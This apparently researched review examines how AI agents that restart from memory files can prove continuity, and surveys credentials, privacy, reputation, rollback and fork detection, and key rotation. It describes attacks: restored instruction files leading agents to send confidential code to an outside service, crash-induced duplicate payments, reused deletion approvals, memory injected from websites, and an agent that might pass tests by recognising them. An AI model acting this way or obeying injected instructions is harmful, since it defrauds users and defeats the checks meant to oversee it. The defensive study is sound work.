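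Shops have a commercial reason to do this to ordinary agents too. Flanagan points out that an agent can compare prices and complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. A shop could refuse such agents and call it a security measure.

Signatures don't require a gatekeeper, which is the best reply to the gatekeeping objection. Under Meunier and Major's draft, anyone with a web address can publish a key there, and a site can judge the key by how the agent using it behaves. A student's agent could then build a record of good behaviour at each site without joining a directory. But this reply fails if most sites let the same few companies decide which agents to accept. If Cloudflare or Visa left the student's agent off its list, thousands of merchants could refuse it at once, even if none had had a bad experience with it.

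Rescorla's approach avoids that problem when agents only read web pages, because a site can limit traffic without knowing who is visiting. It is less useful for a hotel, which may lose a night's income from a single false booking. Sites could reasonably keep ordinary pages open to unsigned visitors and ask for credentials only when an agent tries to do something that could cost the site money.

### Following one person through many agents

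Credentials can also reveal too much about the people behind the agents. Flanagan warns that identifiers could let services link a person's activities in different parts of life. In one example, someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Web tracking might show that the person visited airline sites, while the agent's messages could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the plan to change jobs.

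Plans to make agents accountable could increase this risk. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on how to audit agents that work across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting, with privacy on the agenda. A related draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is intended to let auditors reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action. That would help the traveller prove that an agent exceeded its budget, but it would also create a detailed record of what the traveller wanted and why.

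Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's certificates and logs can expose who works with whom. ATI's log stores hashes of the data that agents send to tools, so an auditor doesn't see the data itself. Hashing does little to protect short or predictable entries, because anyone who can read the log can hash likely guesses, such as students' names, and look for a match.

One way to limit what a credential reveals is selective disclosure. The issuer hashes each claim together with a random number, then signs the list of hashes. To show that the traveller is an adult, the agent reveals that claim and its random number. The hotel recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but learns nothing about the other claims. Two hotels could still compare the signed lists, which are identical if the agent uses the same credential at both. The issuer can prevent a match by supplying many single-use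 credentials, or the agent can use a zero-knowledge proof.

The agent can also use a different keypair for every service, much like the separate pseudonyms of personhood credentials. This protects privacy only partly, because a hotel and a clinic could still link their records through a person's name, payment card or email address. Separate keypairs work best for tasks that need none of these details, such as comparing prices.

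### Separate names split a reputation

Flanagan's privacy concern conflicts with the hotel's need for a track record. Suppose a booking agent has completed 50 bookings at each of ten hotels, using a different key for each hotel. An eleventh hotel would see a new key with no bookings, even though the agent has successfully completed 500.

The ten hotels could sign a receipt for each booking. The agent could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds at least 300 receipts from hotels the eleventh trusts, without revealing which hotels signed them. But an agent that had also abandoned 200 rooms could produce the same proof, because it wouldn't have to disclose the complaints.

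To count complaints against an agent, the hotels need to stop it from discarding a name that has drawn them. Friedman and Resnick's "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers do this by giving each person one name per community. Some anonymous credentials let holders prove that none of the complaints on a list concern them, but these also need an issuer that prevents people from collecting several credentials.

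If an agent uses one name per community, the size of the community determines how widely its reputation is shared and how widely its users can be tracked. If all hotels formed one community, they could warn each other about an agent that abandons rooms, but they could also compile its users' travel histories. A clinic or an employer in another community would see a different name. For ordinary bookings, this seems a better compromise than one name everywhere or a new name at every hotel, but the hotels would still have to agree on who issues the names and how an honest newcomer can appeal a refusal.

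## How can an agent that restarts from files show that it is the same one?

A lasting name lets hotels warn each other about an agent only if the name keeps referring to the same agent. Many agents stop and start several times a day, and the model that drives them keeps nothing between sessions. At each start, a program gives the model text files about the agent's character and past, and the model continues from them. Anyone who can edit, copy or replace those files can change how the agent behaves while its name and key stay the same.

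### An agent made of files

HelixYoda (2026), in *Agent Continuity Protocol*, sets out a typical layout in a draft specification:

```
SOUL.md      character, values and limits; rarely changes
MEMORY.md    a selective summary of past events and lessons
AGENTS.md    operating instructions
state.json   session count, hash of SOUL.md, name of the model
journal/     raw session logs
```

When a session starts, the agent reads state.json and adds one to the session count. It then reads its character, instructions, memory and latest journal entries, and finally confirms to itself, "This is me". *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes soul.py, an open-source program that needs only SOUL.md and MEMORY.md and adds an entry to the memory after every exchange.

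In *The SOUL.md Pattern*, Moto, an AI agent at the company West AI Labs, describes its own routine. Moto reads SOUL.md before anything else, checks three stored statements about itself, and may rewrite the file when it learns something important. This check can reveal that a summary has left something out, or that someone is trying to redefine the agent through a hostile message. It can't reveal a forged SOUL.md if the stored statements were forged to match, because the model will find that they agree with the file.

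An agent's private key is often stored on the same disk as the files it restarts from. In early 2026 the security company Hudson Rock found that malware had copied an OpenClaw user's files, including soul.md, the memory files and device.json, which contains the private key. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*, the malware also took a token that could let an attacker connect to the victim's agent from outside. With the copied files, the thief could have started a second agent with the same character, memories and key.

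A valid signature from an agent that restarts from files proves only that the signer can use the key, not which files the model read before it decided what to sign.

### Four failures

Suppose a booking agent has completed 40 sessions. In session 35, a tour vendor took a 200-euro deposit and disappeared, and the agent wrote a note in MEMORY.md never to pay that vendor again.

The agent's software could keep a hash chain of its sessions. At the end of session n, it hashes all the agent's files together to get a digest Fₙ, and then computes and signs

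hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, Fₙ).

Each link depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can change session 35 without changing every link after it. HelixYoda lists a signed chain as the highest level of proof that an agent is the same one, but doesn't specify how to build it.

The software could also use a trusted counter, a number that can only go up and that whoever controls the disk can't reset. It might be in a chip or on other machines. The software raises the counter to n when session n ends and compares it with the files at the next start.

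**Edited memory.** If someone with access to the disk deletes the warning about the vendor, the agent's messages still carry valid signatures. A file hash exposes the edit only if it covers the edited file and the correct value is stored where the editor can't reach it. HelixYoda's state.json meets neither condition, because it contains a hash of SOUL.md but not of MEMORY.md, and the editor could replace it. The signed chain is better, since the editor needs the private key to sign a new h₄₀. But if the key is in the same folder, only someone who kept the original h₄₀ can detect the edit. The counter doesn't help because the number of sessions hasn't changed.

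In a **rollback**, someone replaces the whole folder with a backup from session 30. The warning is gone, so the agent may pay the vendor again. The old signatures are all genuine, every hash matches its file, and the chain is unbroken up to h₃₀. The session count in state.json has also gone back to 30, but the trusted counter is still at 40, so the start-up code can detect the rollback if it checks the counter.

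A rollback can also be partial. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe to Resume?* that Cline, a coding assistant, lets users restore the project's files while keeping the current task history, or the reverse. If somebody restored only MEMORY.md, the agent would start from a combination of files that had never existed. Checking a single digest of all the files would reveal the mixture, whereas files signed separately would each pass verification.

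In a **fork**, the operator copies the folder after session 40 and runs both copies. Each produces a valid session 41 that follows h₄₀. Ordinary tools make this easy. Wu and colleagues describe how E2B, which rents isolated machines for agents, can start several machines from one snapshot, including running programs. If the copies share a trusted counter, one raises it to 41 and the other finds that its files are out of date. If each copy has its own counter, neither can detect the fork this way.

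If a thief copies the private key and leaves the files alone, the owner's hashes and chain remain correct and the counter is unchanged. The owner may discover the theft when a hotel complains about a booking the real agent never made. A counter can prevent the fraud only if hotels ask for a fresh signed statement of its value and the counter accepts requests only from the agent's own protected program.

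| Failure | Signature on messages | File hash | Session hash chain | Trusted counter | Who has to be watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited memory | No | Yes, if the editor can't reach the correct value | Yes, unless the editor has the key | No | The start-up code, or someone who kept the last link |
| Rollback | No | No, if the old hash comes back too | Only to someone who has seen a later link | Yes | The start-up code |
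| Fork | No | No | Only if observers compare two successors of one state | Yes, if the copies share it | Parties that deal with different copies |
| Stolen key | No | No | Only if the thief adds a competing link | Only if verifiers ask for it | Verifiers and the owner |

All of these checks miss a false memory that the agent wrote itself, for example because it believed a false claim on a web page that the vendor had refunded the deposit. The signature, hash, chain and counter would all be correct.

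### Two successors of one state

To outsiders, a rollback followed by new work looks like a fork. If the restored agent completes a second session 31, two links follow h₃₀. Anyone who has both links can prove that the history split, because the agent's key signed each one.

Such a pair doesn't show what caused the split. The operator may have run two copies, or a thief may have used the key. The split could also be an accident, if a computer sent out h₄₁, crashed before saving its files, and restarted from session 40.

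Observers also have to compare what they have received. Suppose an operator shows one copy to five hotels and the other copy to five more. If two of the ten hotels, chosen at random, compare links, they have a 56% chance of finding the fork, because 25 of the 45 possible pairs hold different copies. If only one of the ten hotels sees the other copy, the chance falls to 20% (9 of 45 pairs), so an operator who wants to cheat just one hotel is less likely to be caught.

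Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) build on this idea in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* by having a service's clients keep track of its history together. For agents, hotels could instead require every link to appear in one public log. That would make a fork obvious but also show everyone how often the agent works.

Forking an agent misleads others only when the operator presents several copies as one. A travel company can legitimately run hundreds of copies of its agent in the holiday season, and it can avoid suspicion by giving each copy its own key and a signed statement that the copy belongs to the same service.

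### Memoir and the crash problem

Security researchers studied rollback long before AI agents, because protected programs also have to save their data on disks they can't trust. In 2011, Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, used a password checker as one example. An attacker who can restore its old data can undo a user's password change. (One of Memoir's designers was Douceur, who had also analysed Sybil attacks.)

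A simple counter stops rollback but can lock the program out for good. If the program raises the counter to 41 and the machine crashes before saving session 41, the newest files on disk are from session 40, and the program will reject them every time it starts. Saving the files before raising the counter avoids this, but then an attacker can cut the power between the two steps and run session 41 again with different input.

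In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens say that after an interruption, a program must either recover its last stored state or stop when it detects tampering. It may stop after an ordinary power cut if it is too strict, or accept old data as new if it is too lenient.

Memoir resolves the conflict by storing a summary of the program's inputs instead of a count. For each request rₙ, it computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

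and saves hₙ in protected memory before running the request. Ordinary software has already saved the previous state and the request on disk. After a crash, it supplies both, and Memoir checks that they hash to the protected hₙ. If they do, the program runs the same request again. An attacker can repeat the last request but can't substitute another one.

This method is safe because the program is deterministic. Given the same state and request, it always does the same thing, so running it again reveals nothing new. Programs that need random numbers can use a generator with a saved secret seed.

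Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request on the hardware of the time. The chip's protected memory could take about 100,000 writes, so a program that wrote to it every second would wear it out in under 28 hours. A faster version wrote only twice each time the computer started, but needed a backup power supply. An agent that wrote once per session, at 20 sessions a day, would take over 13 years to wear out the memory.

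### ROTE puts the counter on other machines

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem for Intel's SGX. In its example, an account holds 300. The attacker sends 100 to one user and 200 to another, restarts the program with its first saved state, and sends another 100 from the account, which should now be empty.

SGX offered counters, but each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and a counter wore out after about 1.05 million writes. It would last two years at one write per minute, or a few days at four per second. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery also deleted all the counters.

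ROTE stores each program's counter on several other protected machines. A restarting program asks them for the latest value and compares it with its files. To tolerate f machines that an attacker has broken into and u machines that don't answer, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

members. A write reaches at least n − u of them, and so does a later read. Those two sets overlap in at least n − 2u = f + 1 machines, so at least one honest machine in the overlap knows the latest value. With one compromised and one silent machine, the group needs four members.

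Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. The only way left to roll a program back was to reset the whole group to its initial state. This protects well if different organisations run the machines, but not if the agent's operator runs them all.

Newer hardware still needs such methods. Current protected virtual machines don't stop someone from restoring an old disk, so *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate defence. Hardware attestation can therefore show that the right program has started even when that program is reading outdated memories.

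### Why an agent can't simply try again

Memoir's recovery method doesn't work directly for an AI agent, because a language model may respond differently when run again on the same input. Small rounding differences can change its output even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent restarts after a payment. The test used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated payments with the same reference number. In ten trials, the agent paid, crashed and went back to a checkpoint from just before the payment. It then made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the second request as a new payment. All ten trials produced a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten trials without a checkpoint.

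The recipient can exploit this. If the booking agent asks the tour vendor's server for a receipt after paying, the vendor can crash the agent with a malformed reply and collect the money again.

Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to the moment after a manager had approved deleting one customer's data. The agent had already used this single-use approval but no longer had a record of doing so, and someone could direct it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only its signature. The server rejected all attempts when it kept a list of used approvals, which stayed up to date because restarting the agent didn't affect the server.

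For payments, one remedy is to have ordinary code derive the reference number from the task, so the number is the same after every restart. Zheng and colleagues propose using a second model to compare each new request with a log of earlier ones, but they have not built this system.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in three agent programs. Their attacks made one release software that still contained malware, another forward mail without permission, and the third pay twice. None of the attacks required forging a checkpoint or breaking into the recovery system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, so most of this literature gives little guidance on how to recover safely.

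### ElephantAgent checks the files before every query

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElephantAgent*, apply the older research directly to AI agents. Their system covers tool descriptions, standing instructions, notes and the session transcript. It works as follows:

1. Before each query, a protected program hashes the current files and tool descriptions.
2. It sends a random number to a ledger that runs on other protected machines, and receives a signed copy of the latest approved hash with that number.
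3. If the hashes differ, the agent stops before the model receives anything.
4. After the query, the program saves a sealed record of what the model and tools produced. It then commits the new hash to the ledger, and only then updates the files.

The record in step 4 helps avoid repeating a model's work. After a crash, the program compares the record with the ledger. If the ledger already has the new hash, the program finishes the update from the record without running the model again. Otherwise, it discards the record. A tool's outside effects can still be repeated. For example, if a payment goes through just before the machine crashes, the agent may make it again when somebody repeats the query.

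The main rollback test used an instruction file that named the approved service for reviewing confidential code. The older version named an outside service, and the newer version replaced it with an internal one. The attacker restored the older version, then a user asked the agent to submit confidential code to the approved service. The unprotected agent, which used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sent the code to the outside service in all ten trials.

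Five other defences also failed. One signed every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures, so it leaked the code in all ten trials. Another compared tool descriptions with stored hashes, but the attacker restored those hashes along with the files. The best of the five leaked the code in seven trials, and in the other three its model happened to judge the old policy unsafe. ElephantAgent blocked all ten attempts and withstood 140 attacks on its own components. Ordinary coding tasks took 2 to 7% longer with it.

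These tests are the best evidence so far that an agent's memory can be protected, but all the machines were in one data centre. The ledger's five nodes ran on two of them, with three on one machine, so the tests show little about how well the ledger works when a machine fails. The machines also relied on Intel TDX, from which other researchers have extracted keys.

Jin and colleagues also assume an honest owner, which is a more basic limit. The owner approves the starting files and any later changes made by hand, and can order a return to an earlier checkpoint. ElephantAgent therefore protects an owner from a hostile computer or cloud company, but it doesn't protect a hotel from an owner who wants the agent to forget a promise. To guard against such an owner, the hotel would need access to the ledger's history and a reason to trust whoever runs the ledger.

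The recovery feature can also help with false memories that an agent wrote itself. In ten trials, a hidden instruction from a website entered the agent's memory. Each time, another model, GPT-6 Astra, read the recorded history and found the step where this happened, and the owner then restored the checkpoint before it. The model raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. Restoring a checkpoint also removes any useful memories from later sessions, and a cleverly written false memory might be much harder to find.

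### Replacing a stolen key

Key pre-rotation lets an agent change keys without losing its identity, because the operator chooses the next key in advance. In the version by Larsen and Moghaddam, it works like this:

1. The operator makes two keypairs and publishes the first public key with a hash of the second. The second private key stays unused.
2. If somebody steals the first private key, the operator publishes the second public key. The second private key signs a hash of both public keys and the time.
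3. Verifiers hash the new public key and check that it matches the published hash.

A thief with the first key can sign messages but can't make a replacement key that matches the hash. In tests of the prototype, verifiers rejected the thief's replacement and accepted the owner's. Changing keys took about a quarter of a second. Other agents' endorsements stayed with the identity, but the operator had to reissue any permissions that the old key had granted to other agents.

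The old key keeps working for an hour by default so that news of the change can spread. During that hour, the thief can publish conflicting statements through different relay servers, and the system can't detect it. A newer identity statement also replaces an older one, so a thief with the first key could apparently publish a statement with a different hash for the next key. Verifiers that had stored the original would detect the change, but new verifiers might not. KERI, an earlier design that Larsen and Moghaddam compare with their own, uses witnesses to catch conflicting statements, but this requires running more servers.

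Pre-rotation also depends on where the operator keeps the second key. If both keys are in the folder that the malware copies, the identity is lost. The second key should be on another device, preferably offline.

### Keeping the key out of the folder

The agent can also keep its private key off its own disk. Bardo, an open-source service for agents, stores the key on a server and signs messages on request. By default, nobody can export the key. An agent can tighten its security settings at once, but loosening them takes 48 hours by default, during which the agent can cancel the change.

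To log in, the agent presents an API key and solves a puzzle that should be quick for a language model and too slow for a person. The agent again has to store a secret between sessions, this time the API key, which the tool's command-line program saves in a file. A thief who copies that file can use any capable model to solve the puzzle and then ask the server for signatures. The advantage is that the thief can't take the signing key and use it forever. Bardo's developer lists who holds the API key between runs among the things not yet built.

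A server could refuse to sign for a rolled-back agent if it compared the agent's files with the last approved hash. Bardo's signing service doesn't make that check.

### What the continuity tools have tested

*arcaeon-continuity* checks whether an agent loses important facts or promises when software shortens its memory. Before the change, the agent lists the ones it must keep, and the tool seals the list with a hash. Afterwards, the agent has to restate them, and the tool reports any differences. If the booking agent had listed the dishonest vendor, the tool would report that the warning was missing.

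The developers say that a successful result doesn't prove that "the same self" answered, and that the tool can't detect the loss of anything the agent failed to list. A thief who has the list can also give the right answers. In a rollback, the old list would match the old files, so the check would miss the change unless somebody had published a later hash.

| Tool | What it protects | Published tests | Main gap |
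|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Continuity Protocol | The order in which an agent reads its files, a session count and a hash of SOUL.md | None | A rollback restores the count and the hash too |
| arcaeon-continuity | A list of facts and promises | 17 software tests, none of which needs a live model | Anything missing from the list |
| Bardo | The signing key | 258 software checks | A thief with the API key can still request signatures |
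| Larsen and Moghaddam's prototype | The identity when a key changes | Key changes on local relays | Conflicting statements on different relays |
| ElephantAgent | Instructions, memory and tool descriptions | Ten trials per attack on a working agent | An owner who cheats |

No published study has tested how the first three tools hold up under attack in a working agent over many sessions. An operator could reasonably use them to catch accidents, but a hotel should give them little weight as evidence about a stranger.

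### Does a good reputation survive an edit, a new model or a sale?

Even a perfect record of an agent's history doesn't settle how much a change to the agent should matter. For example, the booking agent might have 500 successful bookings when its owner edits its memory, replaces its model or sells it along with its ratings, which ERC-8004 allows.

The answer depends on what people think the 500 bookings were evidence about:

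| Change | If trust follows the key | If trust follows the accountable principal | If trust follows measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory edit | Keep the record | Keep the record | Test again |
| New model | Keep the record | Keep the record | Test again |
| Sale | Keep the record | Use the buyer's record | Keep it if the agent behaves the same |
| New key after a theft | Start again, unless the old key named its successor | Keep the record | Keep it if the agent behaves the same |

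The agent's key is the easiest thing to check. It requires no personal information, and the owner has a reason to protect a key that brings in business. But the key can stay the same through every change that makes the agent's past record misleading, including the secret model swap that Ramil and colleagues describe.

A market in used identities makes this worse. Suppose an honest buyer expects the booking agent's good name to bring in 1,000 euros of profit, while a fraudster could use it to collect 3,000 euros in advance payments before the first complaints appear. The fraudster can outbid the honest buyer, so the best reputations may go to the people most likely to abuse them. However, an owner who plans to sell also has a reason to keep the agent's record clean until the sale.

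Following **the accountable principal** works well for debts and broken promises, because an owner shouldn't escape a debt by changing keys or deleting a memory. It also gives the right answer after a sale, since the new owner may have different plans. The main objection is that a well-meaning principal can still run incompetent software. For example, a company with an excellent payment record may install a new model that books the wrong dates. A dishonest principal can also set up a new company, which costs more than a new key but may still be worthwhile. Many small developers also have no public record.

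**Measured behaviour** comes closest to showing how the agent will act next, which is what the hotel wants to know. Menon treats two versions of an agent as continuous if they respond similarly enough to the same inputs. The proposed test for a change is to ask the agent a fixed set of questions, hash the answers and count how many bits differ from an earlier hash. The hash must give similar results for similar answers, so an ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because changing one word changes about half of its bits.

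A harder problem is that a test can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a new version of the booking agent steals only in one situation, which makes up one in every 1,000 requests. The chance that 300 random test questions include that situation is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%,

so the agent passes about three times out of four. If it can recognise a test, it may pass every time.

Few studies have directly measured how agents behave across restarts. Jin and colleagues' rollback test offers indirect evidence, because only the stored files changed and the model stayed the same. With the older instructions, the unprotected agent sent confidential code to the wrong service in all ten trials. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the agent chose a new reference number after each restart, even though the model and checkpoint were the same. Together, these results show that using the same model isn't enough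 to make an agent behave the same way, and that a small edit can matter a great deal. Both experiments tested particular attacks, so they don't show how much an agent's general character changes over dozens of ordinary sessions.

Menon's idea that several files make an agent's identity more resilient also needs testing. If SOUL.md and MEMORY.md contributed independently, an agent that lost one could keep part of its usual behaviour. Menon acknowledges that the files affect each other and that researchers would have to remove them one at a time to measure how much.

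Ramil and colleagues identify an agent by a hash of its model, its behaviour over time, its key and its accountable owner. This combination is sensible because each item covers some changes that the others miss. Their design doesn't use protected hardware, so a remote verifier has to infer from behaviour whether the declared model is really running, and rare misconduct is hard to detect that way.

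The hotel could keep separate records of the principal's conduct and the agent's skill. Unpaid bills and abandoned rooms would count against the principal. Evidence of skill would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. If the model changed, the hotel could keep trusting the principal to pay but go back to small bookings until the new version had a record of its own. If the agent was sold with its software unchanged, the hotel could still use the evidence of skill, but it would judge honesty from the buyer's record.

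Ordinary additions to memory shouldn't reset anything, because an experienced agent is useful partly because it has learned from past bookings. If the session chain splits without explanation, the hotel should pause large bookings and ask the owner what happened.

Memoir suggests that before a new version of a program takes over, the old one should check the new one's identity, encrypt its data for the new one and permanently stop accepting work. An agent could similarly sign a final link that names its successor's key and model. But if the agent is stored in ordinary files, somebody can restore the old version and restart it, so verifiers have to know about the final link or rely on a trusted counter.

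A hotel can check the public ledger to see when an ERC-8004 identity token changed hands, and give less weight to ratings from before that date. But the ledger won't show a transfer if the owner sells the identity by handing over the wallet's private key or by selling the company that owns the wallet.
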